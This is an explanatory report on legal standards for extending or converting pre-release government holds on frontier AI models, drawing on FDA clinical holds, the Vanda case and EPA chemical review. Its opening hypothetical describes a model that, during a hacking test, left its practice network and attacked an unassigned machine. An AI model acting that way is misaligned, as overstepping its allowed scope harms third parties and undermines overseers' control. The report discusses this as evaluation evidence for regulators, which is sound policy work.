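# Legal standards for extending a pre-release hold on an AI model or turning it into a prohibition

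## What must be decided when a hold is about to end

A pre-release hold is a temporary legal bar on releasing an AI model while a government body examines it. Regulators have long used similar holds on experimental drugs and new chemicals. In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed them for the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, partly because some of those models had become good at breaking into computer systems. The difficult legal question arises when a hold reaches its end date and nobody yet knows whether the model is dangerous.

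Suppose a 30-day hold ends tomorrow unless an official signs an order tonight. The examiners planned two tests. In a few runs of the hacking test, the model left its practice network and attacked a machine nobody had told it to touch. The biology test, which measures whether the model helps untrained people make a dangerous pathogen, needs another three weeks. The developer believes its safeguards would stop any misuse, and it has customers waiting.

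### Starting, extending and prohibiting

Starting a hold, extending it and prohibiting release are separate decisions, and an official may need to show something different for each.

When a hold starts, the government has usually not examined the model. If it had to prove that a model was dangerous first, it could almost never examine one. Rules for starting a hold therefore tend to rely on facts visible from outside, such as the computing power used in training or the abilities of the developer's previous model.

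By day 30 the examiners have had a month with the model, so not knowing enough about it is a weaker reason to extend the hold. It matters why the biology test is late, for example whether the developer handed over the model two weeks behind schedule or the agency had too few staff, and what another three weeks would add. If the reasons that justified the first 30 days are enough to justify the next 30, they will justify every later extension too, and the official will have in effect prohibited the model without ever defending a prohibition.

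A prohibition has no end date, and it can continue even if nobody is running a test that might clear the model. A mistaken prohibition can therefore last indefinitely unless someone has the power to reopen the decision.

The government should need stronger evidence to restrict a model for longer, even though the model is exactly as dangerous on day 31 as it was on day 1, because wrongly restricting a safe model does more harm the longer it lasts. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm if a dangerous model is released, and *D* the harm from keeping back a safe one. Restriction is worthwhile when *p* × *H* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *D*, which rearranges to *p* > *D*/(*D* + *H*). If *H* is 100 and *D* is 1 for a month's delay, a hold is worthwhile once *p* passes about 1%. If *D* is 25 for a prohibition, *p* has to pass 20%. These figures are invented, and good ones for a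 real model would be very hard to get, but for any fixed *H*, a larger *D* requires a higher *p*. The calculation also leaves out the value of learning more, which is a good reason to wait for the biology test but not to extend a hold when no tests are under way.

### The four parts of a legal standard

A law that let the official extend the hold "where there is a risk" would leave most of the rule unwritten. A complete standard has four parts:

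- the harm that counts, for instance mass casualties or damage above a stated sum;
- how likely that harm must be;
- the standard of proof, meaning how firmly the evidence must establish that the harm is that likely;
- the burden of proof, meaning which party has to persuade the decision-maker, and so loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The harm and its required likelihood together make up the risk threshold.

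A legal standard can specify a harm and its likelihood but leave out how strong the proof must be and who must provide it. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) points to a trigger in the Homeland Security Act, which unlocks extra help against cyberattacks when a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". A significant incident is one that causes, or is likely to cause, demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public health. The trigger therefore covers a broad range of harms and includes likelihood twice: the incident must be likely, and harm from it must be at least likely. The passages quoted in the paper set no standard of proof and assign no burden of proof, though the paper says that the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) evaluates whether the trigger is met. These omissions seem tolerable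 when the result is money and technical help for possible victims, but they would be a serious gap in a law that kept a product off the market.

Of these parts, people most often confuse likelihood with proof, because both sound like probabilities. Two rules could set the same risk threshold, such as a 1% chance of a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals within a year of release, but require different standards of proof. The first might let the government act if it has reasonable grounds to believe there is a 1% chance of the attack, while the second requires it to show that it is more likely than not that there is a 1% chance.

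Moving from one rule to the other can still decide the case. Suppose the risk depends entirely on whether the developer's safeguards withstand determined attackers. The examiners put the chance of the attack at 0.1% if the safeguards succeed and 5% if they fail, and on the evidence so far they think there is a 30% chance of failure. That is arguably a reasonable basis for believing that the 1% threshold is met, so the official could extend the hold under the reasonable-grounds rule. The official would lose under the other rule, because there is a 70% chance that the true figure is 0.1%. Neither rule requires showing that the attack will probably happen, which would be a far stricter test, equivalent to a risk threshold above 50%.

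The same figures can lead to opposite results, depending on how "likelihood" is read. An actuary would average them (30% of 5%, plus 70% of 0.1%) and report a chance of about 1.6%, which is over the 1% threshold. A judge who treats the 1% as a fact to be proved would find the threshold unmet, because there is only a 30% chance that the model's risk exceeds it. A statute can prevent this disagreement by stating whether "likelihood" means the best overall estimate or a property of the model that the government has to prove.

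### The ladder of proof

Lawyers rank standards of proof from weak to strong. The table applies these standards to one claim from the example, that the model will attack systems it has no instructions to touch.

| Standard | What it requires | Evidence that might reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | A reason to look further, too thin to support a belief | The developer's previous model was a strong hacker |
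| Reasonable grounds, or adequate evidence | Information sufficient to support a reasonable belief, even if the belief may well prove wrong | The attack in the hacking test, before anyone has checked the test for faults |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The claim is more likely true than not | The attack recurs in fresh runs, and a faulty test looks the less likely explanation |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is highly probable | An outside team gets the same result on a different network, with the developer's safeguards switched on |

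Preponderance of the evidence is the only standard with an agreed numerical threshold, more than 50%. The others require judgement, so two careful officials could disagree about whether a single bad run amounts to reasonable grounds.

The burden of proof matters most for the unfinished biology test. If the government carries the burden, a missing result doesn't support its case, and the developer can point out that the result is missing. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, the missing result counts against release.

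### Three possible grounds for an extension

Three natural candidates for the ground on which an official could extend a hold are "reasonable grounds", "substantial likelihood of severe harm" and "unresolved findings". These phrases concern different questions, although they look like weaker and stronger versions of one test.

"Reasonable grounds" sets a standard of proof but not a risk threshold. After the attack in the hacking test, it would probably be easy to show reasonable grounds to believe that the model sometimes ignores its limits, but showing reasonable grounds to believe that it will cause deaths would take much more evidence.

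By contrast, "substantial likelihood of severe harm" sets a risk threshold, though a vague one, but doesn't specify how strong the proof must be. It also requires more than showing that the model has a capability. The hacking test is evidence of what the model can do in a laboratory, but the official would still have to argue what would happen after release, given who would have access and which safeguards would be running. The biology test could not support the government's case until it was finished.

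An unresolved finding is a test result, or a missing test, that leaves open whether the model is dangerous. The official could extend the hold tonight on this ground for either test, without claiming that harm is likely. The ground is attractive because it fits what the examiners know on day 30. But testing never closes every question, so an agency could always name one more experiment, and a slow agency would gain time from its own delay. The ground looks defensible only if the finding bears on a severe harm and the agency names the test that could resolve it and a date for the result.

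### The position in the United States

The official in the example would have no hold to extend under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after a classified assessment of the models' hacking abilities. Section 3 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

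The order contains no rule for what happens on day 31 and no procedure for an extension. It requires no finding that a model is dangerous and sets no penalty for a developer that releases early. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible gaps in the order, including that developers may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to identify the risks. The unfinished biology test is an example of the second gap.

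Trump may have had little choice but to make the scheme voluntary. A month before the order, Ball and Frazier reviewed the statutes that might support compulsory vetting and judged that none was well suited to it. They focused on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies. After the signing, Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that a permit system not authorized by statute would quickly fail in court.

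In practice, the process has been less voluntary than the order's text suggests. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this, and the broad launch followed on July 9. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the export controls as an implicit threat that makes the word "voluntary" meaningless. The Center is an advocacy group and a harsh critic of this administration, and its account of OpenAI's motives is inference, but OpenAI's own statement establishes that a government request changed the launch. However, a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is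 now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Whichever account is fairer, OpenAI waited 13 days for a broad launch with no published standard for how long the wait could last.

The framework might contain such a standard, but the White House has kept it secret. An official told reporters that it was complete by the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The public knows its contents only through people who attended briefings. They told Axios, for its *Scoop* of August 4 (2026), that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs, and employees would have only limited access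 to them. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement. According to Axios' *Scoop* of September 9 (2026), they could not scan or photograph the final document, so some are working from memory.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the framework. It had also asked for records that identify the framework's legal authority. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), published by a little-known outlet called Bot Mutiny, describes the government's October 30 reply and links to the letter. The government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31. One of the exemptions it claimed for that document protects classified information. This seems inconsistent with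 an August remark by a White House official, who defended the secrecy by saying that the administration did not have to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework has any rule for lengthening a review, or what law would support one.

The administration's later steps instead concern how companies check themselves, and do not cover when the government may delay a release. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarizes as a set of internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Officials met the signatories on December 3 and set deadlines of December 31 for an internal safety team and an external auditor, and January 31, 2027, for a review by an independent board committee,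 according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Congress had not settled that question either. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported in mid-November that the American AI Security Act, which would require reviews, had gone to two House committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that one of the rival FRONTIER Act's two authors was still rewriting the bill at the start of December.

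## Clinical holds on drug trials: "unreasonable and significant risk"

One existing rule Congress could copy governs clinical holds, which are orders from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that delay a proposed drug trial or suspend one already under way. The FDA wrote the rule in 1987, and Congress put a version into statute in 1997.

A clinical hold blocks a drug trial that the law would otherwise allow. Companies may not sell a new drug until the FDA has approved it, and approval requires data showing that the drug is safe and effective. Companies can't collect those data without giving the drug to people, so the law makes an exception for trials. Judge John D. Bates described the procedure in a 2020 opinion, *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration* (published on FindLaw). The company behind the trial, known as the sponsor, files an investigational new drug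 application (IND). It doesn't need the FDA's approval to start, and may begin testing 30 days after filing unless the FDA has imposed a hold.

While a proposed trial is on hold, its subjects may not receive the drug. If a trial is already under way, the sponsor can't give the drug to new subjects, and existing patients should stop taking it unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The FDA can also impose a partial hold, which might block a long trial of a drug but allow a short one.

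### What "unreasonable" and "significant" mean

Under the statute, the FDA may impose a hold at any time if a drug poses "an unreasonable risk to the safety of" the trial's subjects. It must consider the investigators' qualifications, the information about the drug, the trial's design, the condition under study and the subjects' health. The parallel provision for medical device trials, reproduced in ComplianceOnline's *IDE Application*, lists the same factors. The regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), adds the word "significant", requiring the FDA to find that subjects face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".

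"Significant" sets a minimum size for the risk. The risk of a mild headache wouldn't meet it, however little anyone stood to gain from the trial. "Unreasonable" depends on whether the risk is worth taking, which nobody can judge from its size alone. Suppose a drug damages the hearts of 2% of the people who take it. That risk could be reasonable for patients with a cancer likely to kill them within months, but surely not for healthy volunteers testing a hay fever remedy. The risk is significant in both trials, but the possible benefit differs. The condition under study and the subjects' health therefore matter much more than they would if the FDA only had to measure the risk.

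A trial's benefits include what doctors will learn from it. The FDA relied on this when it answered public comments on the rule in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987). It explained that putting a badly designed trial on hold spares people the risks of a study with no "scientific or regulatory value". By that reasoning, even a modest risk is hard to justify if nobody will learn anything from the trial.

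As written, the regulation requires slightly more of the FDA than the statute does. The difference is probably small in practice, because a risk too small to be significant will rarely be unreasonable.

The FDA must "find" the risk to impose a hold on the main ground, danger to the subjects, but the regulation doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, which leaves the agency a lot of discretion. The agency has been more specific elsewhere. It needs "reasonable evidence" that a loosely designed study is drawing patients away from a better one to hold the study on that ground, and "convincing evidence" that a drug doesn't work to terminate an IND for that reason. FDA's *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2004) states that the agency may rely on "credible evidence" of serious violations when a hold is necessary to protect subjects.

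### Holding a trial because information is missing

The FDA can also stop a trial without finding that it is dangerous, if the IND lacks "sufficient information" to assess the risks to subjects. The statute permits this because it lets the FDA establish additional grounds for holds by regulation. The agency's current summary, *IND Application Procedures*, gives examples such as an impurity described too poorly to judge its hazard, or animal data that do not support the dose or length of treatment proposed for people. According to FDA's *Clinical Hold Decision*, the agency's drug center uses a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a study avoids unreasonable risk.

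"Cannot confirm" describes an unresolved finding. To impose a hold on this ground, the FDA has to identify the missing information and explain why it can't assess the risk without it. It doesn't have to show that the missing study would probably have bad results. A sponsor can't get the hold lifted by replying that there is no evidence against its drug, because the lack of evidence is the FDA's reason for the hold. The sponsor has to run the study or satisfy the agency another way.

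The FDA can impose a hold for insufficient information only if the missing information is something section 312.23 requires in an IND. The animal tests required there vary with the nature and duration of the proposed trial, so a sponsor needs less evidence to give people a drug for four weeks than for a year. These limits make it harder for the agency to delay a trial for experiments that section 312.23 doesn't require, though that section also contains flexible phrases such as "adequate information".

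The FDA can hold a trial at any stage if the investigators are unqualified, or if the brochure that tells them about the drug is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete. It can also hold a trial for a life-threatening disease if the trial excludes men or women who could have children, on the grounds of a possible risk to their fertility or offspring. It can hold Phase 2 and 3 trials, the later trials that usually test whether the drug works, if the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives".

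In 1987, several commenters objected to the design ground, arguing that the FDA had no mandate to stop a trial merely because it disliked the science. One said that only a well-founded concern for subjects' safety could justify the interruption. The FDA kept the ground but replied that the wording "intentionally places a substantial burden on FDA" to show that the defect is critical. It also exempted Phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people, from the design ground to avoid impeding innovation, accepting that a few poor studies might proceed.

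The missing-information ground has no qualifier like "clearly", and it applies from Phase 1 onwards. The FDA thus made it harder for itself to stop a safe but badly planned trial than one whose safety it can't assess. That seems right, since a badly planned trial mostly wastes money and time, while a drug whose safety hasn't been assessed could injure someone.

### From a hold to a lasting bar

The FDA usually tries to settle a problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. According to FDA guidance on responding to holds, these discussions resolve most potential holds, particularly those about inadequate monitoring of patients.

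If the talks fail, the agency can impose the hold by telephone with a brief explanation, and then has up to 30 days to send full written reasons. In 1987, one commenter asked for 48 hours' notice of a hold for safety reasons and longer notice for others. Another proposed that no hold take effect until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, including a hearing, unless subjects' safety or rights were at stake. The FDA refused because it has only 30 days to review a new trial and because sponsors could make significant changes to a running trial without advance notice. But it agreed to keep holds narrow. If one of six investigators is unqualified, for example, the hold will ordinarily cover only that investigator's study.

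The table shows what must happen at each later step.

| Step | What the FDA must find | What the sponsor can do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Unreasonable and significant risk, insufficient information or another listed ground | Discuss the problem beforehand, unless patients face immediate and serious risk | Written reasons within 30 days, but no limit on the hold itself |
| Removal of the hold | The sponsor has corrected the deficiencies or otherwise satisfied the agency | Submit a complete response, or ask for reconsideration | FDA answers within 30 days of a complete response |
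| Inactive status | All studies under the IND have been on hold for at least a year | Argue that the IND should remain active | 30 days to respond to the FDA's notice |
| Termination | A listed ground, such as unreasonable and significant risk, insufficient information or five years of inactive status | Explain or correct the problem, then request a hearing | 30 days to respond, and 10 days to request a hearing after a rejection |
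| Immediate termination | An immediate and substantial danger to the health of individuals | Submit evidence for reinstatement and have a hearing afterwards | Takes effect at once |

A "complete response" addresses every issue in the FDA's hold letter. The FDA must reply in writing, with reasons, within 30 calendar days, but it also decides whether the response is complete, and the 30 days don't start until it is. If the agency misses the deadline, it telephones the sponsor to discuss progress, and the trial stays stopped. Before the hold, the FDA's silence would have let the trial begin. The FDA planned for some late replies, with a goal of meeting the deadline for 75% of complete responses in fiscal year 1998 and 90% in the four years after that.

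The FDA may move an investigational new drug application (IND) to inactive status after a year on hold, which it described in 1987 as a way to "clear the books". Commenters wanted to exempt sponsors that were still contesting the hold. The FDA declined, but promised sponsors notice and a chance to respond, and said a continuing dispute might be a legitimate reason to keep the IND active.

Termination requires the sponsor to end all its trials under the IND. The current rule, eCFR's *Termination*, requires the FDA to first propose termination in writing and allow the sponsor 30 days to submit a correction or explanation. If the sponsor doesn't respond, the FDA terminates the IND. If the FDA rejects the sponsor's response, it must give its reasons and offer a hearing.

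The grounds for terminating an IND are almost the same as those for a hold. Unreasonable and significant risk is enough for either, and so is insufficient information. Termination gives the sponsor a greater right to be heard, but the FDA doesn't have to find a greater danger, or prove it more firmly, to end a trial than to pause one. This conflicts with the idea that a longer restriction should require stronger evidence. The FDA's best defense is that termination is less final than it sounds because, as the agency pointed out in 1987, the sponsor can still propose new studies under another IND, though it may be quite final for a small company that can't afford the missing study.

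Immediate termination does require a greater danger, but that is because it takes effect quickly. Like a provisional order, it comes before the hearing that a final order would normally require. The FDA's 1987 draft would have allowed it for a significant danger to "the public health". After a commenter objected, the agency changed this to "an immediate and substantial danger to the health of individuals". The final wording omits "unreasonable", so the FDA presumably doesn't have to weigh the danger against the trial's benefits before acting.

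A clinical hold has no maximum length, and the rule never requires the FDA to justify the hold again. The FDA reviews a hold only if the sponsor asks. If the sponsor does nothing, the FDA could terminate the investigational new drug application (IND) for inactivity after at least six years, one on hold and five on inactive status. A hold can therefore move towards a lasting bar even if nobody has learned anything new about the drug.

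### The missing dog study in *Vanda v. FDA*

The case Judge Bates decided in 2020 shows how little the FDA has to prove when it objects that information is missing. Vanda Pharmaceuticals was developing tradipitant for gastroparesis, a chronic but nonfatal digestive disorder that causes nausea, vomiting and pain. In 2016 it proposed a four-week trial, supported by toxicity studies lasting six months in rats and three months in dogs. The FDA let the trial proceed.

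In April 2018 Vanda asked to extend the trial by 12 months. The FDA refused unless the company first ran a nine-month toxicity study in a non-rodent animal. It accepted an eight-week extension, which brought the total to about three months, the length of the existing dog studies. Vanda proposed the 12-month extension twice more, and on December 19, 2018, the FDA imposed a partial hold, citing "insufficient information to assess risks to human subjects." It said in its letter that Vanda lacked the safety data for trials beyond three months.

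Vanda Pharmaceuticals sued in February 2019, arguing in its *Tradipitant Vanda Complaint* (2019) that the FDA had never determined that tradipitant posed an unreasonable risk, and had simply cited a nonbinding guidance document. The second point had some force, because the hold letter stated that nine-month studies "are required" under that guidance, an international set of recommendations on animal testing. Just over a week after Vanda sued, the FDA asked the court to send the decision back so that it could explain it properly. The court agreed, to let the agency "cure its mistakes", and the FDA produced a much longer explanation for the same hold.

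In its new explanation, the FDA said that the three-month dog studies had shown signs of toxicity and that it wanted to know whether these would get worse with longer use. Two strains of rat had reacted differently, so results from another species would help show which reaction was relevant to people. The agency also compared tradipitant with a similar drug, casopitant, and cited research in which long animal studies revealed harms that shorter ones had missed. One paper in the record reported that longer dog studies revealed toxicity absent from rodent studies in 62.5% of cases. Vanda had told the FDA in another application that dogs' bodies process tradipitant much as people's do.

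Vanda replied that the FDA had ignored or misread studies that undercut its position, and had never shown that tests on dogs predict harm to people. It also found a 2005 memo in which an FDA official reported no significant adverse effects in one tradipitant study, but the same official had written that the study didn't adequately characterize the drug's toxic potential.

Bates ruled for the FDA on January 31, 2020. He asked whether the evidence before the agency permitted its decision, and whether the agency had rationally connected the facts to that decision. Courts applying this test give agencies the most leeway on scientific questions within their expertise. Bates therefore didn't decide whether tradipitant was dangerous, or even whether the dog study was more likely than not necessary. The phrase "adequate information" gave the FDA wide discretion, and he found the hold within a "zone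 of reasonableness".

He also rejected the argument about dogs and people, because the statute and regulations require animal tests and so already treat the results as relevant to humans. Vanda complained that the FDA had added new studies to the file without considering the company's own, but he noted that the FDA may impose a hold before hearing the sponsor's evidence. Vanda could have sent its studies to the agency with a written request to remove the hold, which the FDA would have had to decide within 30 days, but the company had called that pointless.

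The decision is good evidence that an American court will uphold a hold based on a missing study. It is weaker evidence that a court would do so if the missing study were the only ground, since the FDA could also point to worrying results for this drug. Bates left open whether Vanda's attack on the guidance would have succeeded against the agency's original explanation. He is also a single district judge, whose ruling doesn't bind other courts.

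The hold was just over 13 months old when Bates left it in place, and it is unclear whether or how it has ended. The FDA lifted a different hold on tradipitant in December 2025. That was a partial hold on long-term studies of the drug for motion sickness, which an FDA letter places under IND 141315, while the court case concerned IND 131545. In October 2025 Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2025) announced a deal in which the FDA would quickly re-examine the partial hold. According to the company's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness* (2025), the hold had capped the trial at 90 doses. The FDA accepted that motion sickness is a short-lived reaction and not a chronic condition, and dropped its demand for a six-month dog study.

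BioSpace's *Vanda Ends 40-Year Motion Sickness Drug Drought With FDA Approval for Nereus* reports that the FDA approved the drug over the holidays that followed, for vomiting caused by motion. Vanda got past that hold without running the missing study, by persuading the FDA that the study was irrelevant to how people would use the drug.

The company has had less success with gastroparesis. In March 2026 the FDA denied it a hearing on its application to sell the drug for that condition (Sutter, *US FDA Denies Tradipitant Hearing, Says Not Enough Efficacy, Safety Data*, 2026). A month later Vanda sued again, over a partial hold that prevents it from studying the drug's long-term safety in gastroparesis patients (Bloomberg Law, *Vanda Sues FDA Over Suspended Drug Study for Stomach Disorder*, 2026). This may be the 2018 hold, which covered the same kind of study, or a later one.

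### Would the standard work for AI models?

If Congress adapted these rules for AI models, it would need to broaden whom they protect. Clinical holds protect the subjects of a trial, whom the sponsor can identify and who have normally consented to take part. Most of the people a dangerous AI model might hurt would never have used it. If hackers used a model to shut down a hospital, a standard that covered only "subjects" would not protect the hospital's patients. The FDA can hold a study for not being "in the public interest", but only if the study isn't designed to be adequate and well-controlled.

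Judging whether a risk is unreasonable is also harder when the people who bear it are not the people who benefit. A cancer patient can accept a 2% chance of heart damage for a chance to live longer. When a model is released, the developer and its customers get much of the benefit, while strangers bear much of the risk and cannot refuse it. A risk that seems reasonable in a trial because the subjects chose it may therefore be unreasonable in an AI release. Strangers can benefit too, for instance if the model helps hospitals find and fix weaknesses in their software. An AI statute could still use the word "unreasonable", but it should specify whose benefits count.

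A legislature would also have to decide whether "significant" refers to the risk to each person or to the total harm. If each person exposed has a one-in-a-million chance of death, the expected number of deaths in a trial with 300 subjects is 0.0003, and most people would call the risk insignificant. If a model exposed 300 million people to the same risk, the expected number would be 300.

The missing-information ground looks easier to transfer to AI, because it doesn't depend on who would be hurt. But it works in drug law partly because selling an unapproved drug is illegal and section 312.23 describes what the sponsor must submit. US law contains no general ban on releasing an unexamined AI model, and an AI statute would need its own list of required tests. Congress would also have to settle how far test results predict harm in the real world. The FDA didn't have to prove that dog studies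 predict harm to people, because the law already assumed it. Unless Congress wrote a similar assumption into the statute, an agency that held a model over a hacking test would have none to rely on.

Partial holds might be the most useful part of the system to copy. The FDA let Vanda give people tradipitant for three months while it blocked a longer trial, and an AI agency could let a developer serve a small group of vetted customers while testing continued. A full public release also seems closer to marketing a drug than to starting a trial, and a drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it. A developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, much as a sponsor can stop giving patients a drug, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

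The lack of a maximum length would be the worst part of the clinical hold rules to copy. A drug sponsor can work towards ending a hold by running the missing study itself. In the example of the 30-day hold, however, government examiners were running the late biology test, so the developer could do nothing to finish it. If an AI law let the government hold a model for lack of information that only the government could produce, the law would need to set a deadline for the test or let the developer submit results from an outside laboratory.

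## New chemicals and pesticides: doubt about safety against likely serious harm

The FDA can put a drug trial on hold because information is missing, without showing that the trial will probably hurt anyone. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a similar power over new chemicals. To stop sales of an existing pesticide quickly, however, the EPA generally has to find that serious harm is likely during the legal proceedings. The difference matters for AI because an official on day 30 of a hold may have plenty of doubt about a model's safety but little evidence that it will hurt anyone.

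### How the EPA reviews a new chemical

Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers chemicals that are new to the American market. It currently requires a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts manufacturing such a chemical. The company must submit any information it has about the chemical's effects on health and the environment, but it doesn't have to run new tests first unless the EPA has already required them under another section.

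The company can't start until the EPA has reviewed the notice and made one of the findings in the table. The last row shows what happens if the agency makes none.

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" | The company may start at once, even if part of the review period remains |
| The EPA has too little information for "a reasoned evaluation" of the chemical's effects | The EPA must issue an order prohibiting or limiting the chemical, and the company may start only on the order's terms |
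| Without sufficient information, the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" | The same kind of order |
| The company will make substantial quantities, and people or the environment may come into substantial contact with the chemical | The same kind of order |
| The chemical "presents an unreasonable risk" | The EPA must restrict the chemical as far as necessary, and may ban it |
| No finding by the deadline | The EPA refunds the company's fee, unless the company caused the delay, and must still decide |

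The EPA can make the insufficient-information finding without any sign that the chemical is harmful. Once it does, it must issue an order, whereas the FDA can choose whether to impose a hold. But the order doesn't have to be a ban. The EPA may restrict the chemical only "to the extent necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk", and the company can manufacture under those limits while it gathers the missing data. For example, if nobody knows whether the vapor from a new solvent damages the lungs, the EPA could let factories use the solvent in sealed equipment but keep it out of household cleaners until the company finishes an inhalation study.

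Section 5 doesn't expressly assign a burden of proof for the review. The EPA writes the findings, but insufficient evidence counts against the company, because the agency must restrict a chemical when it can't tell whether the chemical is safe. For an exemption to test-market a chemical, however, the statute explicitly requires the company to show, to the EPA's satisfaction, that the chemical "will not present any unreasonable risk".

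The EPA can extend the review for "good cause", by up to 90 days in total. It must publish each extension with its reasons, and the company can immediately challenge the extension in court. The statute doesn't define good cause, but the phrase seems to refer to why the agency needs more time. The EPA apparently doesn't have to show that the chemical looks more dangerous than it did when the review began.

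The 90-day cap on extensions limits how much extra time the EPA can formally give itself, but not how long a company might have to wait. If the EPA misses its final deadline, the company gets a refund but still has no permission to start.

Companies probably benefit more from another deadline, which requires the EPA to issue an order restricting a chemical at least 45 days before the review period ends. In a 90-day review, the agency therefore has only the first 45 days to decide on an order, and the company gets several weeks' warning before the order takes effect.

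### What happened to silence in 2016

Until 2016, a company could start manufacturing a new chemical after 90 days if the EPA did nothing, much as a drug trial can begin if the FDA does not respond. To stop the company for lack of data, the EPA had to find that its information was insufficient and also that either the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or large quantities would reach people or the environment. Even then, it could choose not to act.

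A company could also force the EPA into court by objecting to an order banning a chemical that the agency considered an unreasonable risk. According to the notes on repealed text in the U.S. Code, the EPA then had to seek an injunction, unless the objections persuaded it that the chemical presented no such risk.

Congress rewrote these rules in the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The act required the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical, made insufficient information a ground for restriction by itself, and made EPA orders mandatory where they had been optional. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), Congress passed the law partly because of concern that the EPA lacked sufficient authority. But Congress kept the instruction that the EPA must not "impede unduly" technological innovation.

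The 2016 act also changed what "unreasonable" means. Before then, the EPA weighed the probability and severity of harm against the benefits society would lose if it restricted the chemical. It must now decide whether the risk is unreasonable "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". Two chemicals that are equally toxic and reach people in the same amounts should therefore get the same finding, even if only one of them is useful. Under the clinical hold rules, by contrast, a drug's benefits can make an otherwise unreasonable risk reasonable.

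Members of Congress proposed changing these rules again in 2026. *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* (Borst, 2026) reports that a House draft from January would make it harder for the EPA to take more time to review new chemicals. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would also narrow the "conditions of use" under which the agency judges a chemical to uses that are intended, known or "reasonably foreseen as more likely than not".

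That change would put a demanding test where it is easy to overlook. If the EPA thought there was a 40% chance that manufacturers would put an industrial solvent into household cleaners, it would have to ignore that use, however badly the solvent might injure people at home. An AI statute with similar wording could require examiners to ignore a catastrophic misuse that was foreseeable but not probable.

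The Senate's draft, released in February, focuses on new chemicals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). None of the proposals seems to have become law. The American Chemistry Council, an industry lobby group, described three bills as still before Congress in 2026.

### How much suspicion "may present" requires

"May present an unreasonable risk" sounds like a standard almost any chemical could meet. The best guide to its meaning is *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), a decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, about testing a chemical already in use. Section 4 of the same act used the phrase as a condition for making companies test a chemical.

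The chemical, 2-ethylhexanoic acid (EHA), was an ingredient that factories used up while making other products. Consumers never touched it, but about 400 workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year. The EPA thought some of them might spill it on their skin. Animal studies suggested that EHA could harm the liver and the fetus, and similar chemicals had caused cancer in animals.

The manufacturers replied that workers wore gloves, and submitted a survey of glove use and a study of how well gloves kept the chemical out. They also argued that the EPA could require tests only if an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. The EPA criticized the methods of both the survey and the study, and said that a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspicion was enough.

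The court sided with the EPA. It pointed out that the act set a stricter standard, "presents or will present", for restricting a chemical. If the EPA could meet that standard, it would not need to order more research. Congress wanted testing where there was "a basis for concern" but too little information to predict a chemical's effects.

The EPA still had to have a more-than-theoretical basis for suspecting both that workers came into contact with EHA and that the chemical was toxic enough at that level of exposure to create an unreasonable risk. It could infer contact from how factories handled the chemical, without finding a worker who had spilled it. The industry's evidence could have defeated that inference only by showing that contact was merely speculative. Even a single spill could count, because one dose might harm a fetus.

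The court also checked whether substantial evidence supported the EPA's suspicion. It quoted an earlier decision that required the agency to demonstrate "not fact, but doubt and uncertainty", so the EPA needed evidence even to establish doubt. It couldn't have met the "may present" test merely by observing that nobody had studied EHA. Under today's section 5, however, the same observation about a new chemical could be enough on the insufficient-information ground.

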